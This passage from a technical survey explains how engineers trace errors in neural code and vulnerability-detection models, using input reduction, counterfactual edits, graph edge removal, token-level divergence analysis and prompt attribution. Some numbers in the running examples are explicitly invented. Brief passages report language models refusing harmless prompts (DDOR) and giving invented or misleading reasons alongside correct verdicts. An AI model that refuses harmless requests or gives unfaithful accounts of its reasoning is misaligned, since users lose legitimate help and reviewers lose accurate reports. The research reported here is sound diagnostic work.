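
Delta debugging handles this double test badly. It works best when adding code to a sufficient fragment never changes the prediction, which isn't reliably true of neural networks. On the same Java method, delta debugging got stuck at three statements, `size();`, `return;` and `mItems.add(position);`. Deleting any one piece changed the prediction, although deleting several at once would have left `mItems.add();`, which also passes the test.

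WheaCha instead starts with the smallest candidates. In its first step, Reduce, it tries each statement alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on, until it finds one that passes both tests. This could take exponentially many runs, but Wang and colleagues never needed more than three statements in over a million programs. A function with 30 statements has only 4,525 groups of up to three.

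The second step, Mutate, deletes tokens within those statements. If a token can't be deleted, WheaCha replaces it with a name the model has never seen. If the prediction stays the same when `foo.bar` becomes `foo.unknown`, the model used the fact that the code accesses a field of `foo` but didn't need the name `bar`. The final fragments averaged between 6 and 10 tokens, compared with 10 to 17 for delta debugging. Between 49 and 78 percent of them consisted only of single names. In the two models that received data-flow links, fewer than 3 percent of the fragments depended on those links.

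Fragments like these look nothing like the programs the models trained on, so the models' answers for them may be arbitrary. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding hundreds of thousands of fragments to the training data, with labels that students and professional programmers had checked, and retraining the models. WheaCha found the same fragment as before for 93 to 97 percent of the programs, while SIVAND did so for 38 to 46 percent. Some of SIVAND's fragments may have changed only because it found a different 1-minimal program on the second run, but its explanations are clearly less stable than WheaCha's.

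Wang and colleagues also use the fragments to search the training data. If a model predicts the name L, they find the decisive fragment in each training program labelled L and rank the programs by how similar that fragment is to the one behind the prediction. For a method that reverses an array, this search returned a method that reverses a string buffer by swapping characters, while a search that compared whole methods returned one that reverses a linked list.

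For a misprediction, L is the wrong answer, so the search returns the training programs that might have taught the model the mistake. It could find a mislabelled function that shares only a few tokens with the misjudged one, which a search for copies would miss. But similarity doesn't prove that a training program caused the error, so the engineer still has to retrain the model without it to check, as with copies.

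Thirty-two data scientists from one company rated the search on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave it 3.6 for helpfulness in debugging mispredictions, and gave 1.5 to the search that compared whole methods. The participants only gave opinions and didn't have to fix a misprediction. The researchers had also told them beforehand that the technique finds the programs the model learned from, which may have raised the scores. Participants rated their comfort with using the model at only 3.1. Some said that an accurate explanation doesn't help much if it shows a model relying on almost random features of the text.

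### False positives and false negatives

False positives are easier to shrink than false negatives. The engineer removes code in steps, keeping each cut only if the detector still answers "buggy" and the program really is safe. The result is a short, safe program that the detector flags. If ten false alarms all shrink to a `memcpy` call with a correct length check, the engineer has a good candidate for the rule the detector learned.

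The same procedure usually fails for a false negative. Delta debugging assumes that an empty input doesn't show the behaviour in question, but most detectors would classify an empty function as non-buggy. In the running example, where the added line `a = 43;` makes the graph network miss an overflow, the search could delete the write, the array and everything else without changing the prediction. In the previous section's invented scores, Δ was 1.2 for the full program and 3.0 with all three statements removed, so removing them made the "non-buggy" prediction stronger.

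One solution is to require that the bug stay in the program. The search then returns the smallest program it can find in which the overflow remains and the model still misses it. In the running example, the search could remove at most `return 0;`, since the overflow depends on the first three lines and the wrong answer depends on `a = 43;`. This version requires a reliable bug checker, because one that mistakes safe programs for buggy ones would let the search delete the bug.

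If the engineer has a similar program that the model judges correctly, it is better to shrink the difference between the two programs. Zeller and Hildebrandt's isolation algorithm splits this difference into parts and adds one part to the correctly judged program. The result replaces the correctly judged program if the model still answers correctly, or the misjudged program if the model now makes the mistake, so the difference gets smaller in both cases.

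Suppose the engineer starts with the overflow in its correctly flagged form, and the misjudged version has four extra lines after the write:

```
int c = 7;      // 1
a = 43;         // 2
c = c + 1;      // 3
print(c);       // 4
```

Suppose also that the network follows rule 1 and compares the index's last value with the array size. When lines 1 and 2 are added to the correctly flagged program, the network predicts "non-buggy", so lines 3 and 4 were not needed for the mistake. When only line 1 is added, it predicts "buggy". Two runs have therefore narrowed the difference to line 2, `a = 43;`. If every run gives a clear answer, narrowing n differences to one takes only about log₂ n runs. On one line of the Mozilla page, Zeller needed 7 tests to isolate a single decisive character and 26 to shrink the line to its minimum.

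Isolation can also find an error that results from missing code. Suneja and colleagues give an example in which `b` is 57, `a` is 99 and the array has 69 elements. The condition `if (b < a)` holds, so `b` becomes 78 and the next write overflows the array. The graph network flags this version but misses the overflow when the condition is `if (b)`, which also holds. Shrinking the misjudged version alone could not reveal the difference, because the tokens `< a` appear only in the other version.

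The isolated difference explains the error only relative to the comparison program, and only in the code that both programs share. Every program between the two must also contain the bug, or "buggy" would no longer be the correct answer. If the engineer has no suitable comparison program, the first task is to find an edit that changes the prediction.

Some models may reverse these roles. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) examined the language model Gemma-2-2b on 472 samples of C and C++ and found that the model relied on signs of safe code and answered "vulnerable" when they were absent. With such a model, a program that raises a false alarm might shrink to almost nothing, while one with a missed vulnerability might shrink to the safety check that caused the wrong prediction. Running the detector on an empty function first takes little effort and shows which answer it gives by default.

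### Language models

Reduction needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial language models, but each test is then a paid request, and the answer may vary. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) shrinks the worked examples in a prompt that asks a language model to turn descriptions of Python tasks into logical constraints. To handle the variation, it runs each promising shorter prompt twice and accepts it only if the model produces the expected constraints both times. If the second answer differs, the test counts as unresolved and the search tries something else.

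Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, shrinking removed an average of 65 percent of the prompts' characters. It removed most of the ordinary prose but kept most of the logical expressions and their labels. The study preserved correct outputs, so it doesn't explain any errors, but the same double check would suit a false alarm from a language model. For that purpose, an engineer would shrink only the code and leave the instructions unchanged.

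*DDOR* (2026) applies delta debugging to a kind of false positive outside code, in which a language model refuses to answer a harmless prompt. It looks for the smallest part of the prompt that causes the refusal. In one example, that part was "create misleading and convincing hoaxes". Other recent tools shrink inputs to help a language model rather than to explain it. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) shortens the test input that triggers a bug before asking a model to repair the program, and *SEDCoT* (2026) does something similar for translating COBOL.

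The gap between recall and signal-aware recall probably exists in language models too. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes cases where a model correctly calls a function vulnerable but points to the wrong lines because it lacks the code of the called functions. A model's written explanation may not match what determined its answer, so the wrong lines alone don't prove that it missed the real bug. A more direct test would be to repair only the real bug and ask again. If the model still answers "vulnerable", it didn't need the bug to give that answer.

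## Editing the program until the prediction changes

Besides repairing the bug, an engineer can test a prediction by deleting a statement, replacing a name, reordering two lines or adding a new one. A small edit that changes the model's prediction is called a counterfactual edit. It shows what is enough to overturn the prediction, unlike a 1-minimal program, which shows what is enough to keep it. How much we learn from the edit depends on whether it also changed the correct answer.

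### Keeping or changing the meaning

Some edits, such as renaming a variable, don't change a program's behaviour. Others do, and may turn unsafe code into safe code. The table sorts four edits to the longer version of the running example, which the graph network wrongly labels "non-buggy".

| | Prediction stays "non-buggy" | Prediction changes to "buggy" |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept, overflow remains | Rename `a` to `idx` (still wrong) | Delete `a = 43;` (now right) |
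| Meaning changed, write is safe | Move `a = 43;` above the write (now right) | Swap 93 and 43 (now wrong about safe code) |

Suneja and colleagues published the result for deleting `a = 43;`. Their original pipeline replaces both names with `ID`, so renaming can't change the prediction. The bottom row shows what we would expect if the network followed rule 1 and compared the index's last value with the array size.

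Deleting `a = 43;` corrects the prediction but leaves the overflow in place, so the error depended on a line that has no bearing on the correct answer. This is the most useful result an edit can give, although it doesn't show which property of the line mattered.

A flip in the bottom row is much harder to interpret. An engineer who knew only that swapping the two numbers changed the answer might conclude that the network handles array bounds correctly, when it would be wrong both times. Even a flip from one right answer to another can be uninformative. If the engineer takes the shorter version, which the network correctly flags, and adds `a = 43;` before the write, the program becomes safe. All four candidate rules predict "non-buggy" for the new program, so that answer wouldn't favour any of them.

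### Searching for a natural edit

Cito, Dillig and colleagues automated the search for such edits at Facebook in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021). They applied it to three models that review code changes. One predicts whether a change will slow the software down, another whether its test plan should include a screenshot, and the third whether it lets untrusted data spread through the program.

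In their main example, a programmer replaces a call to `genStoreHandle`, which is optimised, with a call to the more general `genHandle`. The first model predicts a slowdown. The search finds that the model would not have predicted one if the new call had been `genSimple`, so the developer knows which call to look at. It works like this:

1. Hide one token behind a blank. A language model trained to fill in blanks proposes replacements that fit the surrounding code.
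2. Try each replacement and run the model under study. Record every replacement that changes the prediction.
3. If none does, keep the token as a candidate. Take the most promising candidate, add a second token to it, and fill both blanks.
4. Continue for a fixed number of rounds, but don't extend a set of tokens that has already worked, since smaller edits are better.

Sometimes a single replacement isn't enough. In another example, the prediction changes only if `genHandle` becomes `genSimple` and a later call to `store` becomes `probe`. A search that grows one candidate at a time could miss such a pair if neither replacement looked promising by itself.

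The search uses the language model to keep the edited code natural. Replacing a return value with `await 5` might also change the prediction, but probably only because the code model never trained on such code. The search also changes every occurrence of a name together, because renaming a class only in the import statement would make no sense to a developer.

Cito and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation by three conditions. M is the model's answer, G the correct answer, P the program and π(P) the edited program:

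- M(P) ≠ M(π(P))
- G(P) ≠ G(π(P))
- π(P) comes from the same distribution as P

The search can't check the second condition because it has no access to the correct answers. Cito and colleagues rely on the model being accurate, so that when its answer changes, the correct answer has usually changed too. This assumption fails when the model is wrong about P. With two classes, an edit that changes the model's answer then makes it give the answer that was correct for P. If the edit also changes the correct answer, the model is wrong again, as in the bottom-right cell of the table. An engineer tracing an error therefore mostly wants edits that fail the second condition, where the correct answer stays the same and the model now gives it.

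An odd edit can also be the first sign that a prediction is wrong. If the only way to stop the slowdown warning is to replace a call that draws part of the user interface, the warning probably had little to do with speed. Cito and colleagues report a strong link in practice between nonsensical edits and mispredictions.

Three engineers and research scientists at Facebook judged 30 predictions, each explained with up to five edits. They found the explanations useful in 25 cases and correctly identified whether the alarm was true or false in 26. Nobody judged the same predictions without explanations, so we can't tell how much the edits helped. Participants distrusted a prediction most when its explanation was unreasonable, which fits the idea that odd edits are a sign of a wrong prediction.

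For the third model, the team compared the edits with reasons that experts had written down. They drew 30 code changes at random and kept the 11 for which the search found an edit of at most five tokens. In 10 of the 11, at least one of the top five edits overlapped with the experts' reasons by half or more. This is a good result for those 11, but the search found no edit that short for the other 19. An older method that deletes tokens instead of replacing them found no explanation for 4 of the 11. When the team compared the two methods on agreement with the experts and then on length, the older method won or tied only twice.

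### Cutting edges in a program graph

If the model is a graph network, edges can also be removed from its input graph. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CFExplainer, which learns a mask over the edges much as GNNExplainer does but looks for the fewest edges whose removal changes the prediction. *CF-GNNExplainer* (2021) had already done this for predictions about single nodes.

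With A as the table of edges and σ(M) as the mask, CFExplainer minimises

α × P(original label | A ⊙ σ(M)) + (1 − α) × distance(A ⊙ σ(M), A)

The first term is small when the detector's prediction changes, and the second is small when most edges keep their full weight. The best α was between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the detector. After training the mask, the software removes the eight edges with the lowest weights. It can then try removing every combination of those eight, at most 255, to find other sets that also change the prediction.

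Chu and colleagues illustrate the idea with an overflow in FFmpeg, a video library. The program reads a chunk size from a web server and uses it to calculate how much to write to a buffer, without checking whether the size is negative. Cutting the single data-flow edge from the chunk size to that calculation changes the prediction to "non-vulnerable". That edge identifies the unchecked value, whereas a subgraph that is enough to produce the original prediction might contain only the calculation and the writes.

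The measured gains are smaller than the example suggests. Across four detectors on BigVul, CFExplainer's edges included a statement that the repair changed in 54 to 61 percent of cases, compared with 53 to 61 percent for GNNExplainer. CFExplainer was better than the six other methods at finding edges whose removal changes the prediction, but it was the only one trained to do this.

Chu and colleagues explain only vulnerable functions that the detector correctly flagged, and consider it unfair to explain false alarms. They warn that biased patterns in the detector undermine the explanations. But someone tracing an error is looking for those patterns, and a false alarm that disappears when one edge is removed is a good place to start.

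A graph with a missing edge may not correspond to any program. If the engineer cuts the data-flow edge from `int a = 93;` to the write in the running example but leaves both statements in place, no C code has that graph, so there is no correct answer to compare with the prediction. A better approach is to remove the same link by editing the source code. Changing `arr[a] = 'X';` to `arr[93] = 'X';` does this and keeps the overflow.

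### Searching for tokens that act together

Chu and colleagues mention an earlier method by Zou and colleagues (2021) that uses a heuristic search to find the tokens behind a vulnerability detector's prediction. It looks for a small set of tokens that together contribute a lot to the prediction, because the effect of one token often depends on another. Trying every set would again take far too long, so the search tries only the combinations that look promising and may miss the best one.

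Zou and colleagues also derive readable rules from the tokens, which experts can use to accept or reject the detector's output. For example, the invented detector in the previous section predicts "buggy" whenever a program contains both an array declaration and a call to `memcpy`. To find this rule, the engineer could make many edited copies of a false alarm and record which tokens each copy contains and what the detector predicts. The detector predicts "buggy" only for copies with both features, so a small decision tree fitted to these records would return the detector's rule.

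A rule inferred from edited copies of a single function may hold only for similar functions. If every copy contained a loop, the records couldn't show whether the false alarm also depends on the loop. Editing a second falsely flagged function that has no loop would settle this.

### Meaning-preserving edits and language models

*Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes a test in which two language models, Qwen2.5-Coder and SemCoder, predicted what a short Python function returns. SemCoder answered correctly on its first try, while Qwen2.5-Coder needed a hint that its first answer was wrong. Both models failed when the researchers renamed the variable `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`.

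The full study covers nine models and five edits: renaming variables, mirroring comparisons, swapping the branches of an `if`, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and unrolling the last steps of a loop. It also counts the programs that a model got wrong originally but right after at least one edit, which belong in the top-right cell of the table above. Dividing this count by the model's total errors gives the share that an edit corrected. The study uses two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and CruxEval, and all figures are percentages.

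| Model | Errors, LiveCodeBench | Share corrected | Errors, CruxEval | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.4 | 79 | 40.4 | 33 |
| SemCoder | 52.0 | 70 | 49.4 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2 | 61.4 | 44 | 73.5 | 29 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 49.5 | 30 | 51.1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.9 | 93 | 14.0 | 33 |
| Gemini 3 | 0 | none to correct | 23.2 | 67 |

A large share of these errors may have come from the way the code was written, but some of the corrections may be luck, because each program had up to ten edited versions, two for each edit, which gave a model up to ten more chances to get it right. Giving the model the unchanged program just as often would test for this. The 93 percent for GPT-5.2 is also based on only about 14 errors.

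Orvalho and Kwiatkowska emphasise the drops in accuracy, which reach 70 points for Gemini 3 after loop unrolling. That figure is probably misleading, because unrolling is possible only in programs with a suitable loop and the percentages seem to count all the programs in the benchmark. After unrolling, GPT-5.2 scored 29.0 percent and Gemini 3 scored 29.6 percent, which is about what two nearly perfect models would score if only 30 percent of the programs had such a loop.

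Vulnerability detection is similarly sensitive to such edits. *Beyond True or False* (2026) scores the reasons that language models give for calling code vulnerable. Meaning-preserving edits lowered the F1 score for this reasoning by 26.7 percent with a basic prompt and by 14.5 percent with a prompt that named the types of weakness to look for. The researchers read the answers and found that one model's output explicitly identified the inserted code as a disguise. When a model detects the edit, the experiment itself may affect its answer, so the answer is poor evidence of how the model handles ordinary code.

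Edits can also shift a model's predictions in one direction whether or not the code is vulnerable. *LLMxCPG* (2025) presents a detector that combines a language model with code property graphs. Meaning-preserving edits to PrimeVul functions lowered the detector's precision and raised its recall because they made it more likely to flag any function. If an edit corrects a missed vulnerability, the engineer can check the result by making the same edit in a few safe functions. If the model starts flagging those too, the edit has only made it more likely to flag code in general.

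A security patch changes a program's meaning, but it is a useful edit because the correct answer is known before and after it. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five language models to detect vulnerabilities. Models trained without written reasoning were good at telling vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones, but they wrongly flagged many patched versions of vulnerable functions. Their answers also got worse after meaning-preserving edits. Training with written reasoning reduced both problems but made the models miss more vulnerabilities.

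The highest rate of changed predictions comes from an experiment that didn't try to preserve the program's meaning. *Documentation vs. Code Patterns* (2026) studies a language model that predicts which exceptions a test should expect, and replaces the tokens that have the highest attribution scores. Of 19,805 correct predictions, 97 percent changed within 30 replacements, and half of those changed within four. In 82 percent of cases, the token whose replacement changed the prediction was a newline. These changes alone don't show whether the model relies heavily on layout or just handles text badly when a newline has been replaced.

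### Choosing among several edits

The search by Cito and colleagues found a single edit for one code change and 124 for another. Several edits can each be valid, because a prediction that depends on two features will change if either is removed. To decide which to show, the team ranked edits by how much each lowered the model's score, and preferred edits whose replacements were close together because developers found scattered ones confusing.

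These preferences make sense for a developer who wants to understand a warning. For tracing an error, the best edit is usually one that keeps the program's meaning and changes as little else as possible, so in the running example, changing 43 to 80 is more informative than deleting the whole line.

The edit should also move the contrast score Δ well past zero, so that numerical noise can't explain the change. But the edit with the largest effect out of hundreds may simply be the one that produced the strangest program. That edit is worth trying on other programs the model gets wrong before drawing any conclusion from it.

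### Checking that the meaning stayed the same

Even routine edits can change what a program does. Turning `f() < g()` into `g() > f()` changes which function runs first, which can change the result if `f` modifies something that `g` reads. Rewriting a Python `for` loop as a `while` loop that counts positions fails if the data has no length.

A compiler catches some of these mistakes but can't show that two programs behave alike. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska ran each edited program against its benchmark tests, which is a stronger check but covers only the inputs in the tests. For example, a function that adds up the even numbers in a list and a faulty rewrite that always includes the last number both return 6 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. They differ only when the last number is odd.

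An equivalence check covers many more inputs. Bounded model checking translates a program into a logical formula, up to a fixed number of loop steps, and a solver searches for an input that violates a stated condition. If the condition is that the original and edited programs return the same value, any input the solver finds is one where they return different values. *Artificial Intelligence for Reliable Code*, a project page by Orvalho, notes that C has mature tools for this and Python does not. The project's tool, PyVeritas, therefore uses a language model to translate Python into C first. For some models, the translation is correct 80 to 90 percent of the time, so a reported difference may come from the translation rather than the edit.

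Vulnerable code needs a further check, because two programs can return the same value when only one of them overflows. Comparing compiled code can also miss the difference. Nothing in the running example reads the array, so an optimising compiler could remove the write and produce identical machine code for the safe and unsafe versions. The engineer should instead compile without optimisation and run the program with a tool that reports out-of-bounds writes. The tool should report the same write before and after the edit.

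### When an edit supports a causal claim

Data about a model's errors can easily suggest a false cause. *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) compared how well a code-generating model predicted the tokens of buggy methods and of their repaired versions. Bugginess had an association of about 0.67 with the model's loss, but the loss also correlated strongly with the number of tokens in a method, at about 0.87. After the researchers controlled for length, the effect of bugginess was about −0.0002, practically zero.

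A variable like length that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome is a confounder. The standard correction compares buggy and fixed code at each value z of the confounder and then averages:

p(y | do(t)) = Σ_z p(y | t, z) p(z)

The left side is the distribution of the outcome y if someone sets the treatment t (here, buggy or fixed code) instead of observing it. In do_code, the method from Palacio and colleagues, the researcher draws a graph of the assumed causes, uses it to choose which variables to control for, estimates the effect and then tries to refute the estimate. For instance, replacing the treatment with random values should bring the estimated effect close to zero. The estimate is only as reliable as the graph, and it describes a model's average behaviour, so it can't explain a single misprediction.

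An engineer who edits a program has an advantage over someone with only past data because the engineer controls what changes. If the model, the settings and the rest of the input stay the same, and the result recurs, the edit caused the change in the prediction. This conclusion doesn't require a graph of causal assumptions, but it applies only to that edit in that program.

Most edits alter several features, so it is harder to show that a particular feature caused the change. The best remedy is a control edit with the same side effects. In a hypothetical test, an engineer takes 200 programs with overflows that the network correctly flags and adds a legal assignment to the index after each write. The network now misses 140 of the overflows. When the engineer instead assigns the same number to a new variable, the network misses only 20. This gap would show that assigning to the index has a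 large effect beyond that of making the program longer or adding a small number to it. Because the edits cover many programs, it would also be evidence of how the network usually behaves on programs of this kind.

None of these experiments shows how the network computes its answer or which programs in the training data led it to that answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) presents CHIVE, a system of AI agents that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and investigates it by editing prompts. The paper likewise treats the resulting explanations only as claims about behaviour, and judges them by whether they help predict what the model will do on related inputs.

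In the running example, if the network follows rule 1, it should miss the overflow when the added line sets `a` to 54, the last legal index, and catch it when the line sets `a` to 55. If the training labels followed the mistaken sentence in Sestili and colleagues' definition, which counts an index equal to the array's length as safe, the network should start catching the overflow at 56 instead.

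## Tracing errors in generated code

A detector gives one answer for each program, and an engineer can edit the program to see what changes that answer. A language model writes a program token by token, and each prediction depends on the request x and on all the tokens before it:

p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

One bad token can ruin a program even if every later token is a sensible continuation. A crash on one line may result from a mistake ten lines earlier.

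A generated program also has no single correct version to compare it with. A function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n can use a loop or return `n * (n + 1) // 2`. If the engineer's reference solution uses the formula, a token-by-token comparison would wrongly mark the start of the loop as an error. Here the engineer has to find both the wrong token and the correct one needed to compute the contrast score Δ.

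### Finding where the program went wrong

First-divergence analysis looks for the earliest token after which a correct program became unlikely:

1. Take a failing test and check that the test itself is right.
2. Find the faulty line, for example by looking for the smallest repair that makes the test pass.
3. Cut the output off at several points up to the end of that line. From each point, let the model write the rest many times, and count how many of the programs pass.
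4. Find the token after which almost none of them pass. Replace it with another likely token and check that most programs now pass.
5. Calculate Δ for these two tokens and divide it among the parts of the request and the earlier output.

The following example uses invented probabilities and counts. The request is for a Python function `total(n)` that returns the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, including n. The model writes:

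```
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        s += i
    return s
```

`total(3)` should return 6 but returns 3, because Python's `range` stops before its second argument. The smallest repair changes `n` to `n + 1` in the `for` line. Most current models would get this right, but the steps are the same for a harder program.

| Output kept | Programs that pass, out of 100 |
|---|---|
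| `def total(n):` | 36 |
| Up to `s = 0` | 17 |
| Up to `for i in range(1, n` | 17 |
| Up to `for i in range(1, n)` | 2 |
| The whole function | 0 |

The number of passing programs falls by 19 when the model starts a loop and by 15 at the closing bracket. The loop was riskier than the formula but not a mistake, since 17 programs still pass after it begins. Only two pass after the closing bracket, and they make up for the loop stopping too early by returning `s + n`.

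Just before the bracket, the model's next-token distribution looks like this:

| Next token | Probability | Programs that pass, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| `)` | 0.80 | 2 |
| `+` | 0.16 | 98 |
| All others | 0.04 | 0 |

Δ is ln(0.80 / 0.16), or about 1.6, which is above the threshold of 1 from the earlier checks. If `+` had been more likely than the bracket and sampling had picked the bracket anyway, Δ would be negative. The error would then come from sampling, and lowering the temperature would help more than searching the prompt for a cause.

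Tan and colleagues found that many failures have no such token. If the model starts with an unsuitable algorithm, the count may be close to zero from the first line, and the engineer has to compare whole approaches instead of tokens.

### Choosing which tokens to test

Continuing 100 times from each of 30 tokens takes 3,000 runs. Esmaeili (2026), in *TokenScope*, presents an interactive tool that can help shorten the list. While a model writes code, the tool records each token's probability and rank, the gap between the two likeliest tokens, and the entropy of the distribution:

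H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. At the bracket in the example, the gap is 0.64 and the entropy is about 0.60, treating all the other tokens as one. The user can replace any token with one of the listed alternatives or with other text. The model then continues from there, and the tool keeps both versions as branches of a tree. The tool also parses the code, so it can average these values over an expression, a statement, a line or a block.

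Testing only the five least certain tokens would take 500 runs instead of 3,000, but uncertainty is a poor sign of error. The model might give the variable name `s` a probability of 0.40 and `result` 0.35. That choice is much closer than the one at the bracket, but either name is fine. The list would also leave out any mistake the model makes with high confidence. Esmaeili reports no test of whether the tool helps people find errors. The tool can analyze only Python code, and it needs token probabilities and attention weights, which rules out many commercial models.

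### The self-attribution fallacy

Once the engineer has the two tokens, an attribution method can divide Δ between the request and the code written so far. *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2023) defines scores for generated code this way. In its example, a model revises a Java method and writes the token `setTitle`. The tokens with the highest scores are `setTitle` and `title` in the original method and `void` in the model's own output.

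The scores of earlier output tokens are easy to misread. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, describes an engineer who wants to know why a summary contains a made-up fact. Most of the score falls on the summary's preceding words and little on the source document, so the engineer concludes that the document didn't matter. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The preceding words did help predict the next one, but the scores don't show which part of the document led to the made-up fact, which is what the engineer wanted to know.

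Nguyen measured the effect with integrated gradients on 120 general-knowledge questions, using the language model OLMoE-1B-7B. The model's own earlier output received 29 percent of the total score, the question 25 percent and the system prompt 10 percent. The remaining 36 percent went to formatting tokens. When Nguyen held the earlier output fixed and scored only the prompt, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed considerably. The rank correlation with the original was 0.63, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same. The answers had at most 16 tokens, and Nguyen didn't test code. In a long program, the earlier output could receive a much larger share.

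In the off-by-one example, the code before the bracket might get 70 percent of the score, because `range(1, n)` is such a common phrase in Python. The engineer could easily decide that rewording the request is pointless. A better test is to keep the output up to `range(1, n` exactly as it is and change only the request. These values are again invented:

| Request | Δ for `)` against `+` |
|---|---|
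| Unchanged | 1.6 |
| Without "including n" | 1.7 |
| With "so total(3) is 6" added | −0.9 |

The words "including n" lowered Δ by only 0.1, so the model made little use of them. But adding a worked example to the request corrected the error, even though the earlier output was the same.

What the engineer should hold fixed depends on the question:

| Question | Held fixed | Parts that can get a score |
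|---|---|---|
| What made the bracket likely at this point? | Nothing | Request and earlier output |
| Which words of the request made it likely, given the code so far? | Earlier output | Request |
| Which words of the request made the whole program likely? | The whole program | Request |

For the last question, the target is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the program's tokens. The engineer should also keep the same target throughout, because changing it can change how the prompt tokens rank. Nguyen found rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 between prompt-token rankings based on a token's logit, its probability and its log-probability.

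Integrated gradients needs one more precaution on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. The selection of subnetworks can change abruptly along the path the method follows. The scores then don't add up as they should, and taking more steps doesn't reliably help. With 200 steps, the median discrepancy on Nguyen's model was 47 percent. Fixing the selection to the one used for the real input reduced the discrepancy to 17 percent.

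If the engineer holds the earlier output fixed, the test misses any influence that passes through that output. For example, the words "from 1" in the request may have led to `range(1,`, which made the bracket likely. To include this indirect influence, the engineer has to change the request and let the model write the whole program again.

### Scoring parts of a prompt with FeatureSHAP

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FeatureSHAP, which systematically tests how parts of a prompt affect a model's output. It has three replaceable components. A splitter divides the prompt into meaningful parts, such as a task description or a constraint. A modifier deletes some of the parts, and the model under study responds to the shortened prompt. A comparator measures how similar the new output is to the original.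 FeatureSHAP uses these similarities to estimate a Shapley value for each part. A 200-token prompt might have only eight parts, which leaves 256 combinations instead of 2²⁰⁰.

For prompts in English, another language model splits the text into parts, and the software checks that joining them reproduces the original exactly. FeatureSHAP compares programs using CodeBLEU, a measure of overlap in tokens, syntax and data flow. CodeBLEU is a poor choice for tracing a small bug because it would rate the wrong and corrected versions of `total` as almost identical. An engineer could instead compare the share of programs that pass the failing test. A part of the prompt would then get a high score if it made a correct program more likely.

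Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP by adding irrelevant text to prompts and measuring how much of the total score, which is 1 for each prompt, went to that text. In the first test they added a nonsense sentence, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar. In the second they added part of another prompt from the same benchmark. The tasks were writing Python code and summarising it. The table gives the range of average scores across four models, where lower is better:

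| Added text | Method | Writing code | Summarising code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense sentence | FeatureSHAP | 0.010–0.029 | 0.017–0.049 |
| Nonsense sentence | Random scores | 0.161–0.180 | 0.173–0.194 |
| Part of another prompt | FeatureSHAP | 0.009–0.025 | 0.017–0.035 |
| Part of another prompt | GPT-5-mini | 0.014–0.028 | 0.022–0.031 |
| Part of another prompt | Random scores | 0.146–0.170 | 0.163–0.190 |

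These results are less impressive than they look. To ensure that the added text was irrelevant, the team kept only cases in which the output was identical with and without it. The added text's Shapley value is calculated partly from that same comparison, so the selection itself helps keep the score low. GPT-5-mini did nearly as well just by reading the prompt and output and guessing the scores, so noticing that a sentence is out of place is almost enough to pass the test. The test also doesn't show whether the parts of the prompt that did matter got the right scores.

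In a survey, 37 people, mostly graduate students, rated six of FeatureSHAP's explanations. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness, but participants could only judge whether the highlighted parts looked important to them. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but ignored the others.

### The model's stated reasons

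Many current models write out their reasoning before the code, and the first divergence may be in that reasoning. If the model wrote before `total` that the loop should stop before n, the bracket is the natural continuation. An explanation that the engineer requests afterwards is weaker evidence, because it can't have influenced the code. The model generates it as a new prediction, with the faulty program in its input.

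A model's answer can be right when its stated reason is wrong. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, give an example in C, shortened here:

```
cache_remove(cache, key);   /* removes entry e */
if (--e->refs == 0) {
    free(e->name);
    free(e);
}
audit_log(key, e->name);
```

The code has a use-after-free, a read of memory that the program has already released. The last line reads `e->name` after the two calls to `free`. A language model correctly reported a use-after-free but located it in the second line, with the explanation that `cache_remove` had already released `e`. In fact, that function only removes a key from an index. An out-of-date comment misled the model, and it also misled a second language model that was checking the explanation.

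Two security experts read the explanations that four recent models gave for 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. About 60 percent of the correct "vulnerable" verdicts came with invented or unverifiable claims, though the breakdown by model suggests that this share varies a lot. Between 19 and 34 percent of responses contained unverifiable claims about called functions or project conventions, and only one of the four models often cited outside knowledge. Hu and colleagues also found flawed reasoning as often with correct verdicts as with incorrect ones, so a bad explanation isn't a sign that the verdict is wrong.

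The tool VERA has the model fill in a record of every pointer, memory operation and change of state instead of writing free text, then checks the entries against the code. In the example, the record lists a release in `cache_remove` and omits the two real ones, which is easy to detect. VERA exposed 87 percent of the reasoning errors that a language model missed when judging free text. But it checks only whether the reasons are consistent and fit the code, so a reason can pass even if it had no influence on the answer.

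In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave models the formal rules of a small C-like language and had them predict whether a program runs successfully and, if not, which rule it breaks. The three strongest models sometimes correctly called a program invalid but cited the wrong rule. On programs written by people, with a median of 19 lines, they made this error in 63 to 169 of 5,832 predictions, depending on the model. On random programs with a median of 786 lines, they made it 597 to 1,003 times in a similar number of predictions.

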